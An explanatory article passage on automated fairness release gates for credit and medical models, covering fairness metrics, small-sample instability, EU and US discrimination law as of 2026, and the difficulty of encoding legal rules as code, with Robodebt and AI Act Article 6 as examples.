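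A model that classified everyone as healthy would miss every case but still pass both fairness checks, with gaps of 0.00. Only a separate accuracy check could block it.

In *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024) focused on missed diagnoses because these can leave patients untreated. They rebuilt a published type of model on a larger set of heart records and found that it missed 24.9% of the women with heart disease and 13.2% of the men. In a separate experiment, a model designed to reduce such differences had a smaller gap in missed diagnoses than a standard model (0.19 compared with 0.28), but it was also less accurate (82.9% compared with 86.3%). A demographic parity check would be a poor way to find such a gap because it does not compare predictions with diagnoses.

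### One patient can change the result

With 20 women in the validation set, changing one woman's prediction moves the women's rate by 0.05, the largest gap the gate allows. Suppose the model flags 19 of the 41 men (46%). It passes if it flags 9 women (45%) and fails if it flags 8 (40%).

The equalised-odds check is even less stable, because only 5 of the women have heart disease. Suppose the model finds 19 of the 23 ill men, or 83%. It can pass if it finds 4 of the 5 ill women, or 80%, but if it also finds the fifth, the gap rises to 0.17 and the gate blocks it.

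Most of this variation is due to chance. If a model flagged 45% of men and 45% of women in the wider population, its parity gap would still exceed 0.05 about 70% of the time in random samples of 20 women and 41 men. To estimate the gap to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the researchers would need about 760 patients of each sex.

Hossain and colleagues also tested models on a separate dataset of 70,000 records, which is large enough that chance affects the results much less. Two models had parity gaps of 0.01 and 0.02 without any correction. By the formula above, disease rates for men and women in that dataset can differ by no more than about 9 percentage points. This success shows that the gate can work when base rates are similar, which is when the definitions conflict least.

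The paper also sets two limits for the parity gap, 0.10 in the initial audit and 0.05 at the deployment gate. Hossain and colleagues report a gap of 0.07 during monitoring after release and describe the model as compliant. That gap is within the audit limit but would have failed the deployment gate. They call the thresholds "pragmatic design choices". A clinic that copied the design would need to decide which limit applies after release.

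### Is approximate fairness enough?

The impossibility results are strictest when the rates must match exactly, which organisations rarely need. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the arithmetically possible combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate (the share of real cases the model misses) and PPV across a wide range of base rates. Requiring exact equality left 3,640 combinations on their grid, all with equal base rates. Allowing each rate to differ by up to 10 percentage points between groups left 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many possible combinations when the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

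They also derived a formula for a version of the problem that replaces predictive parity with equal accuracy. If t is the tolerance and d is the difference in base rates, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that can satisfy the constraints is:

```
share = 4t/d − 4t²/d²
```

For the lender, with a tolerance of 0.05 and a difference of 0.10, the share is 1, so every pair of error rates is possible. For the Cleveland patients, with a difference of 0.30, the share is 0.56.

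The lender's original model almost meets a 5-point tolerance under the stricter version with predictive parity, but the false positive rates, 10% for group A and 4.4% for group B, are too far apart. If the lender lowered the cut-off for group B slightly, so that the model flagged 63 of the group's defaulters and 48 of its creditworthy borrowers, group B's false positive rate would become 5.3%, its true positive rate 63% and its PPV 57%. All three would be within 5 points of group A's.

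Yet a creditworthy borrower in group A is still almost twice as likely as one in group B to be wrongly refused a loan. When error rates are low, a tolerance of 5 percentage points can allow a large relative difference. The model also flags 20% of group A and 11% of group B, so it still fails demographic parity at that tolerance. The next section discusses whether the lender may lawfully use a different cut-off for each group.

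Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for groups of people that a model could flag while keeping all three measures within tolerance. For a Taiwanese loan dataset, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, they found such a group no matter how many people the model had to flag. For a diabetes dataset, where 90% of women and 45% of men had the disease, they found one only when the model flagged 5% to 10% of patients. For a Ukrainian exam in German, where the base rate was 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students, they found none.

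These results show that a fair selection exists, but not that a lender could find it. The search used the true outcomes to choose whom to flag, whereas a real model has to choose from incomplete information, before anyone knows who will default. Base rates closer to 50% also made the search easier. On the grid, rates of 40% and 50% allowed more combinations than the lender's 10% and 20%, although both pairs differ by 10 percentage points.

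Other researchers build models that aim for several kinds of fairness at once. Bell and colleagues describe a method by Hsu and others that optimises demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together, and another by Celis and others that came close to perfect fairness with little loss of accuracy. A lender could use such methods to plot its options, for example how many more defaulters it would approve for each point it cuts from group A's false positive rate. It could then discard any model that is worse than another on every measure. Among the remaining models, improving one measure worsens another, so the software needs weights to choose between them. If an optimiser selects a single model, someone has supplied those weights, perhaps unknowingly by accepting the default settings.

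*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues that people can build responsible AI despite inconsistent definitions of fairness. It cites work suggesting that theoretical results overstate the trade-offs that occur in practice and that some conflicts depend on assumptions about how the data arose. This is a fair reply to anyone who would give up on measuring fairness because of the theorems. It helps less with the Cleveland gate, where the base rates differ by 30 points and the limit is 5.

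### Enforcing a choice once someone has made it

The theorems do not prevent a program from choosing a definition. An organisation could write a rule that selects equalised odds for medical models and predictive parity for credit models, and the pipeline could apply it to every release without further human input. The rule's author would already have made the choice for all of those releases. A later section covers who should make that choice and how long it should hold.

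Software is well suited to enforcing a definition of fairness once people have chosen it. For the heart model, a hospital might decide that missed diagnoses matter most and limit how much their rate can differ between men and women. The gate could enforce that limit on every version and report the parity gap for information only. It could also send the model to a person if either group has fewer than a set number of patients with the disease. The Cleveland model would go to a person every time, because its validation set has only 5 women with the disease.

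The gate also needs to record the base rates, because a change in them can alter the result even if the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose the lender has equalised the odds, with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, and allows a parity gap of 0.06. With default rates of 20% in group A and 10% in group B, the gap is 0.05 and the model passes. If a factory closure raises group A's default rate to 25% and the next version has the same error rates, the gap becomes 0.075 and the gate blocks it.

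## Can a fairness score show that a model is lawful?

Suppose the lender chooses the impact ratio and version 15 passes the gate at 0.82. A rejected applicant can still sue for discrimination. A court may accept the ratio as evidence, but what it proves depends on which groups the parties compare, why the lender uses the model and which law applies to the loan. In the United States it also depends on the date, because federal agencies rewrote several of the relevant rules in 2026.

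### Indirect discrimination in EU law

EU law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or race. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. For example, Lufthansa hired only pilots taller than 1.65 metres, a rule that does not mention sex but excludes more women than men. A credit model that never receives an applicant's sex can cause indirect discrimination in the same way.

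Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that a program cannot determine whether this has happened. A claimant must show that a harm has occurred or is likely, that it significantly affects a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with the effect on other people in a similar situation. The lender can then justify its rule or rebut the claim. Wachter and colleagues reviewed judgments of the European Court of Justice and national courts and found very few fixed rules or thresholds for any of these stages.

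The claimant must first define the disadvantaged group. EU directives prohibit race and sex discrimination in goods and services, but cover age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only at work. The ratio of 0.286 by age in the German loan data would therefore not breach these directives, though many member states give more protection than the directives require. Claims based on combined characteristics are harder still. In the *Parris* case of 2016, the European Court of Justice declined to recognise discrimination based on age and sexual orientation together when neither ground succeeded alone. A gate that compares older women with everyone else could therefore reveal a real disadvantage that this court would not recognise as discrimination on a combined ground.

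The comparison group depends on whom the disputed rule could affect. Wachter and colleagues give the example of Amazon, which faced accusations that its hiring software was biased. The right group might be everyone in the world whom the job advertisement could reach, only the people who applied, or only the qualified applicants. The same software can produce a different ratio for each group.

No fixed number determines how large the disparity must be. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), two women challenged a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. About 77% of men and 69% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The European Court of Justice thought the gap looked too small, but said a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time. Britain's highest court then decided that the gap was large enough but rejected the claim because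 it accepted the government's justification. A gate with a threshold of 0.80 would have passed the rule without any review of whether the gap was large enough or justified.

A justification needs a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary. Avoiding bad debts is a legitimate aim for a lender, but a judge would still have to decide whether the lender needed this particular model to achieve it.

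Wachter and colleagues regard the flexibility as deliberate and valuable because it lets judges consider the kind of harm, the history of the group and conditions in the country concerned. A developer who writes a threshold into software takes part of that decision away from judges. Wachter and colleagues argue only that automating fairness "may be impossible" under current law, which is a weaker claim than the article's title. A legislature could enact a numerical limit for a gate to enforce, but lenders in the EU currently have no official number to use.

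### Equal within each loan, unequal overall

The choice of comparison can reverse the result. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to a lender that offers two loans.

| | Women: applied / approved | Men: applied / approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan A | 20 / 12 (60%) | 80 / 48 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Loan B | 80 / 24 (30%) | 20 / 6 (30%) | 1.00 |
| Both loans | 100 / 36 (36%) | 100 / 54 (54%) | 0.67 |

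Women and men have the same chance of approval for each loan, but women are approved less often overall because most of them apply for loan B, which the lender approves half as often as loan A. A gate would block the model if it pooled the applications, but pass it if it checked each loan separately.

The right comparison depends on why women apply for loan B. If it is a riskier product and customers choose freely between the two, comparing within each loan seems fair. But if the lender's website steers women towards loan B, or if there is no good reason for loan B's stricter criteria, the choice of loan is part of the disadvantage, and comparing within each loan would hide it. The approval data would be the same in every case, so a court would need evidence about the website and the criteria. It would also have to decide which of the lender's practices the claim is about.

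Pooling can also hide a disparity. Suppose 80 women and 20 men apply for loan A, and the lender approves 50% of the women and 70% of the men. For loan B, 20 women and 80 men apply, and the lender approves 20% of the women and 37.5% of the men. In total, it approves 44 of the 100 women and 44 of the 100 men, so the overall ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 1.00, even though the ratio is 0.71 for loan A and 0.53 for loan B.

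### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues propose a standard statistic for such cases, conditional demographic disparity. It starts from a simpler comparison:

```
disparity = group's share of refusals − group's share of approvals
```

In the table above, women receive 64 of the 110 refusals (58%) and 36 of the 90 approvals (40%), so the disparity is 18 percentage points. The conditional version repeats the calculation among applicants who are alike in some relevant respect, here the loan they applied for. Women receive 20% of both refusals and approvals for loan A, and 80% of both for loan B, so the disparity is zero for each loan. In the second example, the overall disparity is zero, but it is about 13 points for loan A and 12 for loan B.

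Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a tool for checking models, combines the subgroup results into an average weighted by the number of applicants. A single average is convenient for an automated pass/fail check, but opposite disparities can cancel out. If one type of loan had a disparity of 10 points against women and another, with the same number of applicants, had one of 10 points against men, the average would be zero.

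Wachter and colleagues offer the statistic as baseline evidence. They want courts and companies to measure disparity consistently, while judges continue to decide what it means. The statistic has no built-in threshold, and someone has to choose which characteristics applicants must share to be compared.

A common statistic is still useful because automated discrimination is hard to notice. Applicants rejected by a model rarely know how others were treated, and they don't have a clue such as an insulting remark from a loan officer to make them suspect discrimination. Companies can also choose the measure that makes them look best. In the first example, the lender could truthfully report a ratio of 1.00 while its critics truthfully reported 0.67. If the lender had to publish both the overall and conditional figures, readers would see that the choice of loan explains the difference and could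 ask about that choice.

The method is limited in practice because each further condition splits the applicants into smaller subgroups. If a lender has only 200 applicants, dividing them by five loan types, five income bands and four regions makes 100 subgroups with an average of two applicants each. A lender that keeps adding conditions can also explain away almost any disparity, so a reviewer needs to ask why each condition is included.

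### The four-fifths rule

The US counterpart of indirect discrimination is disparate impact, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The employer required a high-school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black workers than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, the agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

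If a company accepts 60% of 10,000 men and 51% of 10,000 women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.85, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of 900 people. If it accepts 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.75, which fails the rule, but the difference is only three people and could easily be due to chance. Even a statistically significant disparity does not prove that a test is unlawful, because the guidelines allow an employer to keep a test that it has properly validated.

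Software developers kept the four-fifths threshold but dropped most of the qualifications attached to it. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) describe how researchers turned one part of disparate-impact law into a metric, named it after the whole legal doctrine, and built it into popular fairness toolkits. IBM's AI Fairness 360 has a function called `disparate_impact` that returns the ratio of selection rates between groups. The University of Chicago's Aequitas toolkit uses 0.8 as its default tolerance. Watkins and colleagues argue that this creates a false impression of legal relevance and new opportunities for harm.

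The agencies used 0.80 to identify employers who might need a closer look, but the lender uses it in its gate to reject credit models automatically. If the lender wants 0.80 as its own policy, it needs its own reasons for choosing that threshold.

New York City's Local Law 144 uses the same ratio but sets no threshold. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city must have each tool independently audited no more than a year before using it, and publish a summary of the results. The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. An employer with a ratio of 0.60 can therefore comply, but failing to publish the results breaks the law whatever the ratio. A low published ratio could still help a rejected candidate bring a claim under another law. Local Law 144 mostly requires records,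 which a pipeline can check.

### Justifications and alternatives

The main US law on job discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact case under this law. It comes from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the government on law. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its purpose with less disparate impact.

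The impact ratio is relevant only to the first step, and it is not enough to complete that step because it does not identify the cause of a disparity. In the two-loan example, a claimant with a ratio of 0.67 would still have to show whether the disparity came from the model, the website or the criteria for loan B.

Title VII does not define business necessity. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer should validate a test that has an adverse impact, for example by showing that scores predict performance. The Office of Legal Counsel, however, argues that a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. On this view, background checks and aptitude tests are presumptively acceptable. A test with a given impact ratio might therefore need a full validation study under the Guidelines but only a plausible explanation under the Office's reading.

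Software can help most with the third step. A developer can train hundreds of versions of a model, with different inputs and settings, and look for one that predicts equally well with a smaller disparity. Suppose version 15 is 80.0% accurate with an impact ratio of 0.75, and the search finds another model with the same accuracy and a ratio of 0.84. The lender would struggle to explain why it kept version 15.

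The choice is less obvious if the alternative is 79.6% accurate. On the lender's 2,000 test borrowers, the net difference is eight people, which could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, the alternative would make 400 more errors in every 100,000 applications. The Office of Legal Counsel would require the alternative to work "just as well", taking its cost into account, so it would probably reject this one. The statute refers only to an "alternative employment practice", and the stricter wording comes from court decisions. A search can measure the loss in accuracy, but someone has to judge whether it is small enough to call the two models equally effective.

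Searching for a better model also has legal consequences. A company that finds one and ignores it has documented the kind of refusal that a claimant needs to prove. That is a reason to decide before the search who will review the results.

### Using group membership to pass the gate

A lender can raise an impact ratio simply by lowering the cut-off for the disadvantaged group. In the earlier example, a slightly different cut-off for group B brought the lender's error rates within 5 percentage points of each other. Whether a separate cut-off is lawful depends on what the groups are. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits US lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction. If group B consists of women, a separate cut-off treats applicants differently because of their sex and is generally unlawful. If the groups are regions,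 the Act does not prohibit separate cut-offs as such, though a region can stand in for race. In the EU, a separate cut-off for women would be direct discrimination unless an exception applied.

US lenders used to have more room to favour disadvantaged groups through special purpose credit programmes, which serve people who would probably not get credit on ordinary terms. Under the 2026 changes described in *12 CFR Part 1002*, creditors can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes these regulations under the Act.

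Failing the four-fifths rule does not justify treating groups differently. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. Minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates, well below the rule's 80% threshold. The Supreme Court still ruled against New Haven, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The exam appeared relevant to the job, and nobody had identified an equally good alternative that the city had refused.

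Other methods use group membership only during development. The developers of the German credit model reweighted the training records by gender, and a model corrected this way does not need an applicant's gender to make a decision. The law on these methods is less settled. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. By this reasoning, reweighting by race could be intentional discrimination, and perhaps so could choosing one model over another because of its impact ratio. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the third step of Title VII, which penalises an employer for refusing a less discriminatory alternative.

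In *Ricci*, the Court said that employers may consider how to give everyone a fair opportunity while they are designing a test. New Haven acted after candidates had taken the exam and knew they might lose promotions. A developer can point to this distinction, because version 15 has not yet scored a real applicant and adjusting it looks more like designing a test than discarding results. The argument is weaker for a pipeline that automatically adjusts a model until its ratio reaches 0.80, because the pipeline's logs would show that the adjustments had no other purpose.

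### US law in December 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so agencies have been changing their own regulations and enforcement instead.

The most important change for the lender is in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since the 1970s, the regulation had recognised an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*, under which a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test. The CFPB reasons that the Act lacks the kind of language about effects that courts have found in other statutes. Defenders of the old rule can cite the Senate report on the 1976 version of the Act, which stated that courts and agencies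 were free to consider effects as well as motives. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a lender can violate the Act through effects alone.

The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026, but two lawsuits challenge it. The plaintiffs in the first, filed in May, include companies that test credit models for bias (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), which expects an appeal whichever side wins. Two community organisations filed the second lawsuit in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

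Home loans are different because the Fair Housing Act also covers them. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that Act in 2015, but warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. In January 2026, the federal housing department (HUD, 2026) proposed deleting its rules on discriminatory effects and leaving the matter to the courts. Deleting the rules would not overturn the 2015 decision.

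In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The guidelines were still in force then, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

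However, employers cannot safely stop testing their hiring software. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII and that individuals can still bring disparate-impact claims under federal and state law. Former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer that relied on the opinion and stopped testing could face a private claim with no evidence to defend itself.

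Other agencies have made similar changes. The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July 2026, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports. The Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate-impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

An impact ratio of 0.67 for women therefore has a different legal meaning in each of these settings:

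| Use of the model | What the ratio means in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Car loans under US federal law | The revised Regulation B does not recognise a claim based on effects alone. The ratio may still help to show intent. |
| US home loans | It can support a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, along with evidence of what caused the disparity. |
| US hiring | A private claimant can use it in the first step of a Title VII case. |
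| Hiring in New York City | The employer must publish it, and can also face a Title VII claim. |
| Loans in the EU | It can be evidence of indirect sex discrimination, which the lender may be able to justify. |

Whether a score points to a legal problem also depends on the date. On July 20, 2026, a ratio of 0.67 on car loans could have supported a claim under Regulation B's effects test. A day later the regulation no longer contained that test, although the model and its borrowers had not changed. If the courts set the change aside, the ratio could support such a claim again. The lender's gate would return "deny" throughout, because its rule contains only a number. To know when to review the gate's rule, the lender would have to record which law it is meant to implement, which loans it covers and when a lawyer last checked it.

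## Why does turning law into code require interpretation?

Anyone who writes a law as code for a release gate has to decide what each of the law's conditions means. Sometimes this is hard because a single word is vague. People also misread rules that lawyers find clear, or replace what the law requires with something easier to calculate.

### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated vague words with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but whether it covers a bicycle, a toy car or a tank installed as a war memorial is less clear. Lawyers call this feature of language open texture. As Heydari and Leowald (2026) explain in *Closing the Loop*, Hart thought that a general word has a "core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of doubt", and that judges must use discretion in the doubtful cases.

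The council could try to remove the doubt by defining "vehicle". If the word means anything with wheels and a motor, the ban covers a disabled visitor's mobility scooter but not a horse-drawn carriage, which may be the opposite of what the council wants. A longer definition could fix both cases and still be unclear about a delivery robot that walks on legs. Lawmakers sometimes leave a word open on purpose, so that the law can apply to technology they cannot foresee.

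Court decisions can reduce the doubt. Heydari and Leowald describe an account by the philosopher John Horty, in which courts rank the reasons for and against applying a word each time they decide a case. Suppose a court decides that a moped is a vehicle because it has a motor and is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. A later court must then treat a fast motorised scooter as a vehicle too, but must not treat a child's tricycle as one, because it is slow and has no motor. The moped decision does not settle whether an ambulance is a vehicle, because the first court never considered emergencies. The next court can decide either way, and its decision adds to the ranking.

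### Ambiguity, gaps, exceptions and conflicts

Open texture is only one of the problems that a programmer meets in a legal text. The others need different solutions.

| Problem | Example in the park | What the programmer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Open texture | Is an electric scooter a "vehicle"? | A judgement about the case, or an earlier decision to follow |
| Ambiguity | "No vehicles unless the driver has a permit." Does a permit guarantee entry? | A choice between a few possible readings |
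| Gap | The council sets parking fees for cars and motorcycles but not for vans. | A new rule, or a way to report that there is no answer |
| Exception | Ambulances may enter. | A ranking of the exception above the ban |
| Conflict | Another rule requires the gardeners to mow with a tractor every week. | A reason to rank one rule above the other |

An ambiguous sentence has a limited number of readings, and a programmer can list them. In *The Legislative Recipe*, Ma and Wilson (2021) describe how the legal scholar Layman Allen listed eight possible readings of a section of an American sales law on when a seller may cancel a contract. Courts tend to adopt only one, because other sections of the law provide context. A programmer who worked from that section alone could easily choose one of the other seven.

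Exceptions are common in law, and logicians have a good method for them. In defeasible logic, a rule holds unless a stronger rule defeats it:

```
rule r:   vehicle    =>  may not enter
rule s:   ambulance  =>  may enter
ranking:  s > r
```

An ambulance is a vehicle, so both rules apply, and the ranking lets it in. Without the ranking, the program would draw no conclusion, as Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*. Drafters often supply the ranking through phrases such as "despite section 4" or "subject to section 5". *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) converts these phrases directly into code. If the drafters did not say which rule prevails, as with the gardeners' tractor, the programmer has to find grounds elsewhere in the law for choosing one.

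### Three coders and one copyright law

*Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trained people would produce the same code from the same law. The three participants were research assistants with legal training who already worked together on a project to encode Australian legislation. In the first week, each separately coded four sections of the Copyright Act on fair dealing, which allows people to use protected works for purposes such as research, criticism, parody and news reporting. They defined terms, such as "the purpose is research or study", then combined them into rules.

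The researchers compared the coders in pairs. The three pairs matched on 0%, 1% and 12% of their terms, and no pair had a single rule in common. Before the second week, the coders spent two hours agreeing on key terms. They then separately coded three other sections, on what copyright covers and how people infringe it. This time the pairs matched on 52% to 63% of their terms, but only one pair matched on any rules, and it matched on 3% of them.

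Much of the mismatch was a matter of style. The software counted two terms as the same only if the text matched, so a different tense or an extra "the" made them different. The researchers then cleaned the code by standardising the names and repairing rules that would not run:

| Average match between pairs | Terms | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, as written | 4% | 0% |
| Week 1, after cleaning | 40% | 17% |
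| Week 2, as written | 58% | 1% |
| Week 2, after cleaning | 85% | 39% |

Even the cleaned figures overstate the legal disagreement, because coders can write the same rule in different ways. One might write "if A or B, then C" as one rule and another might write it as two. But some differences could change the outcome of a case. One coder treated "research or study" as a single term, although an Australian court has considered research and study separately. Another coder split the phrase into eight. The Act lists five matters that a decision-maker must consider when judging whether a use for research or study is fair. One of the three coders did not record these as obligations.

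A follow-up experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), gave eight law students in Bangladesh a step-by-step method for defining terms and rules. Working in two groups with training and supervision, they matched on 87% of rules. Without supervision, they matched on 18%, or 38% if differently worded rules with the same meaning are counted as matches. They had already learned the method by then, so training alone does not seem to be enough.

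The low scores may also reflect the difficulty of the law. In both experiments, the coders had the least help with the fair dealing sections and the most with the sections on what copyright covers. Fair dealing depends more on context, so coders might have disagreed about it even with the same help. Both experiments were small, but they show that a shared vocabulary helps and that a company should not assume two qualified people will write the same gate from the same law. They do not show that the matching rules were correct, since two coders can make the same mistake.

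### Adding a lawyer to the team

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) studied correctness in *Code-ifying the Law* by asking 15 teams to build a tool that tells people which of their debts will survive bankruptcy. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. All worked from the same short extract of the US Bankruptcy Code on debts from fraud, family support payments and student loans.

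Part of the extract is clear. Courts agree that each debt must be assessed separately, so someone who owes money for fraud may still get relief from a student loan. Only two of the 15 tools handled this correctly, one from each type of team. Some tools stopped asking questions once a user reported one kind of debt, so the user would never learn about relief for another. Several teams of computer scientists thought that fraudsters could escape their debts by taking out a student loan. One participant said this did not seem right but was how the text appeared to read.

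The extract also contains an open-textured term, "undue hardship". Bankruptcy can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause undue hardship, and American courts use two different tests for it. None of the nine computer science teams noticed that the phrase was legally uncertain. Six passed the question on to the user, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left hardship out, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel. All six mixed teams recognised the problem. Five made the courts' tests stricter and more definite to make them easier to program, and the sixth referred users to a lawyer.

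The law students usually understood the extract, but the code often did not reflect their understanding. They wrote outlines and flowcharts that left out what should happen when a user had several debts, so their partners had to guess. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the tool. The successful pair kept returning to the law as they worked, and the law student learned enough about the code to write instructions in a similar form.

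These were students with at most five hours for the task, so their error rate is probably higher than an experienced company's would be. The division of work is realistic, though. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) reports that lawyers in French government agencies write a detailed specification, which programmers then turn into code, often without looking at the law again. A lender divides the work in much the same way when its legal team sends developers a list of requirements. Merigoux and colleagues recommend that a lawyer and a programmer write the code together, with the legal text and the program side by side.

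### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example of a program applying the wrong reading of the law on a large scale. The government introduced it in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave employers' totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided the total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

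Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then stops work to study. She claims a student benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. Her annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. A program that uses this average assigns her $1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight of her studies. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200, the program calculates an overpayment of $400 a fortnight, or $5,200 in total, even though she owes nothing.

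Averaging gives the right answer only if a person earns about the same all year. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, cites figures showing that about 53% of Australian casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods. The tax year also runs from July to June, while the academic year starts near the beginning of the calendar year, so the woman's situation was common among students.

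The law was not especially vague on this point. In November 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The department that designed the scheme had not identified the law as an obstacle in an internal paper. Averaging can be a reason to ask someone about their income, but it cannot prove a debt by itself. The scheme did ask people to explain discrepancies, but in effect they had to disprove debts that the government had not proved, because the scheme could rely on the average if they did not answer or could not find payslips that were several years old.

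Automation then repeated the error. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each year of records, according to extracts from the inquiry's report published by Self-Employed Australia. Witt and colleagues note that the automated scheme produced hundreds of thousands of wrong debts. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that the scheme continued until November 2019, despite heavy public criticism from 2016. That month, a federal court ordered, with the government's consent, that averaging alone was not enough to establish a debt. The government later settled a class action worth more than $1.8 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

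The program did what its designers intended, so better programming would not have prevented this. Someone with legal authority needed to stop the scheme, and there was already advice that could have justified stopping it.

### Classifying a system under Article 6

For the lender in the EU, an early legal question is whether a system is high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act, because most of the Act's technical duties depend on the answer. A system can be high-risk because its purpose is on an annex's list of sensitive uses, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. A listed system is exempt if it poses no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their finances or reliability.

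The lender's credit model is easy to classify because nobody needs to interpret "significant risk". A form can include questions on whether the model assesses people or companies, whether it assesses their creditworthiness, and whether it evaluates personal data to do so. The model assesses people's finances, so it is on the list and profiles them, which makes it high-risk.

Suppose the lender also has a tool that copies each payment from applicants' payslips into a table for a loan officer. The lender treats the tool as part of its credit assessment. Under Article 6, a listed system can avoid being classed as high-risk if it meets one of four conditions, such as performing "a narrow procedural task". The Act's preamble gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example, so the payslip tool probably qualifies. The next version of the tool also calculates an average monthly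 income and labels some applicants "irregular income".

| Question about the new version | How the lender can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does it process data about individual people? | A form: yes |
| Can the loan officer see the original payslips? | A form: yes |
| How often does the officer change the tool's figure? | The system's logs: in 2% of cases |
| Is this still a "narrow procedural task"? | A legal reading |
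| Does the "irregular income" label amount to profiling? | A legal reading |
| Does the tool pose a "significant risk of harm"? | A legal reading |

More facts can help with the last three questions but cannot settle them. For example, Article 6 treats a system's influence on decisions as relevant to its risk. If officers change only 2% of the figures, the tool may be accurate, or officers may be accepting whatever it produces. Someone could compare the figures with the payslips to find out, but they would still have to decide how much influence is too much.

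Article 6 is also ambiguous about how its parts fit together. It exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, then adds that this exemption "shall apply where any of the following conditions is fulfilled". There are at least two ways to code this:

```
Reading 1:  exempt = meets a condition
                     AND does not profile people

Reading 2:  exempt = meets a condition
                     AND poses no significant risk
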